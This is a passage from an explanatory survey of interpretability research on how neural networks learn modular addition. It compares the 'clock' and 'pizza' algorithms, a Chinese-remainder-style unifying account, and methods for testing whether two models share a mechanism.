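Two papers from 2025 dispute this account, in which learned routing leads to a different procedure. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 satisfies both. Similarly, though only approximately, each group of neurons in the networks favours a set of possible answers, and the groups together single out the right one.

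Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that trained networks do not learn the clock in practice. They grouped neurons by the spacing they respond to and studied each group's combined activity. The networks Zhong published as examples of the clock and the pizza both produced the filled disc expected of a pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, fixed and learned attention gave nearly the same result, though the small difference was statistically significant.

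Networks with matching shapes can still differ. Zhong's two examples also differed in how symmetrically their outputs responded to small changes in the two inputs, with scores of 99% for the pizza and 33% for the clock. Researchers do not fully agree on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the clock and the pizza as evidence of multiple solutions but also notes the later attempt to unify them.

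### Choosing a level of description

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains that even two networks of the same design can differ in detail, because their random starting weights determine which spacings they adopt. They may still use the same formula with different values of w. The clock and pizza formulas differ, but both fit the more abstract procedure that McCracken and colleagues describe.

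All correct networks are the same at the most abstract level, because they all add modulo 59. A shared description is therefore informative only if it makes predictions that could fail. McCracken and colleagues' account predicts that the number of different spacings grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks fit this well. The distinction between clock and pizza instead predicts which sums a network will get wrong when researchers leave it only one circle.

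*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) argues that explanations should rest on what separately trained models share. This makes sense for explaining how transformers in general solve a task, but changing one model also requires knowing details that vary between runs, such as which head copies the name in that model.

A method for deciding whether two models share a procedure needs testing on models whose procedures are known. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) creates such cases by training transformers of different sizes to carry out the same explicit program. The transformers have two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer, so a method cannot match their components by position. Transformers trained on other programs for the same task provide cases that a good method should recognise as different. Pretrained language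 models are not trained to carry out an explicit program, so a method that passes these tests may not work on them.
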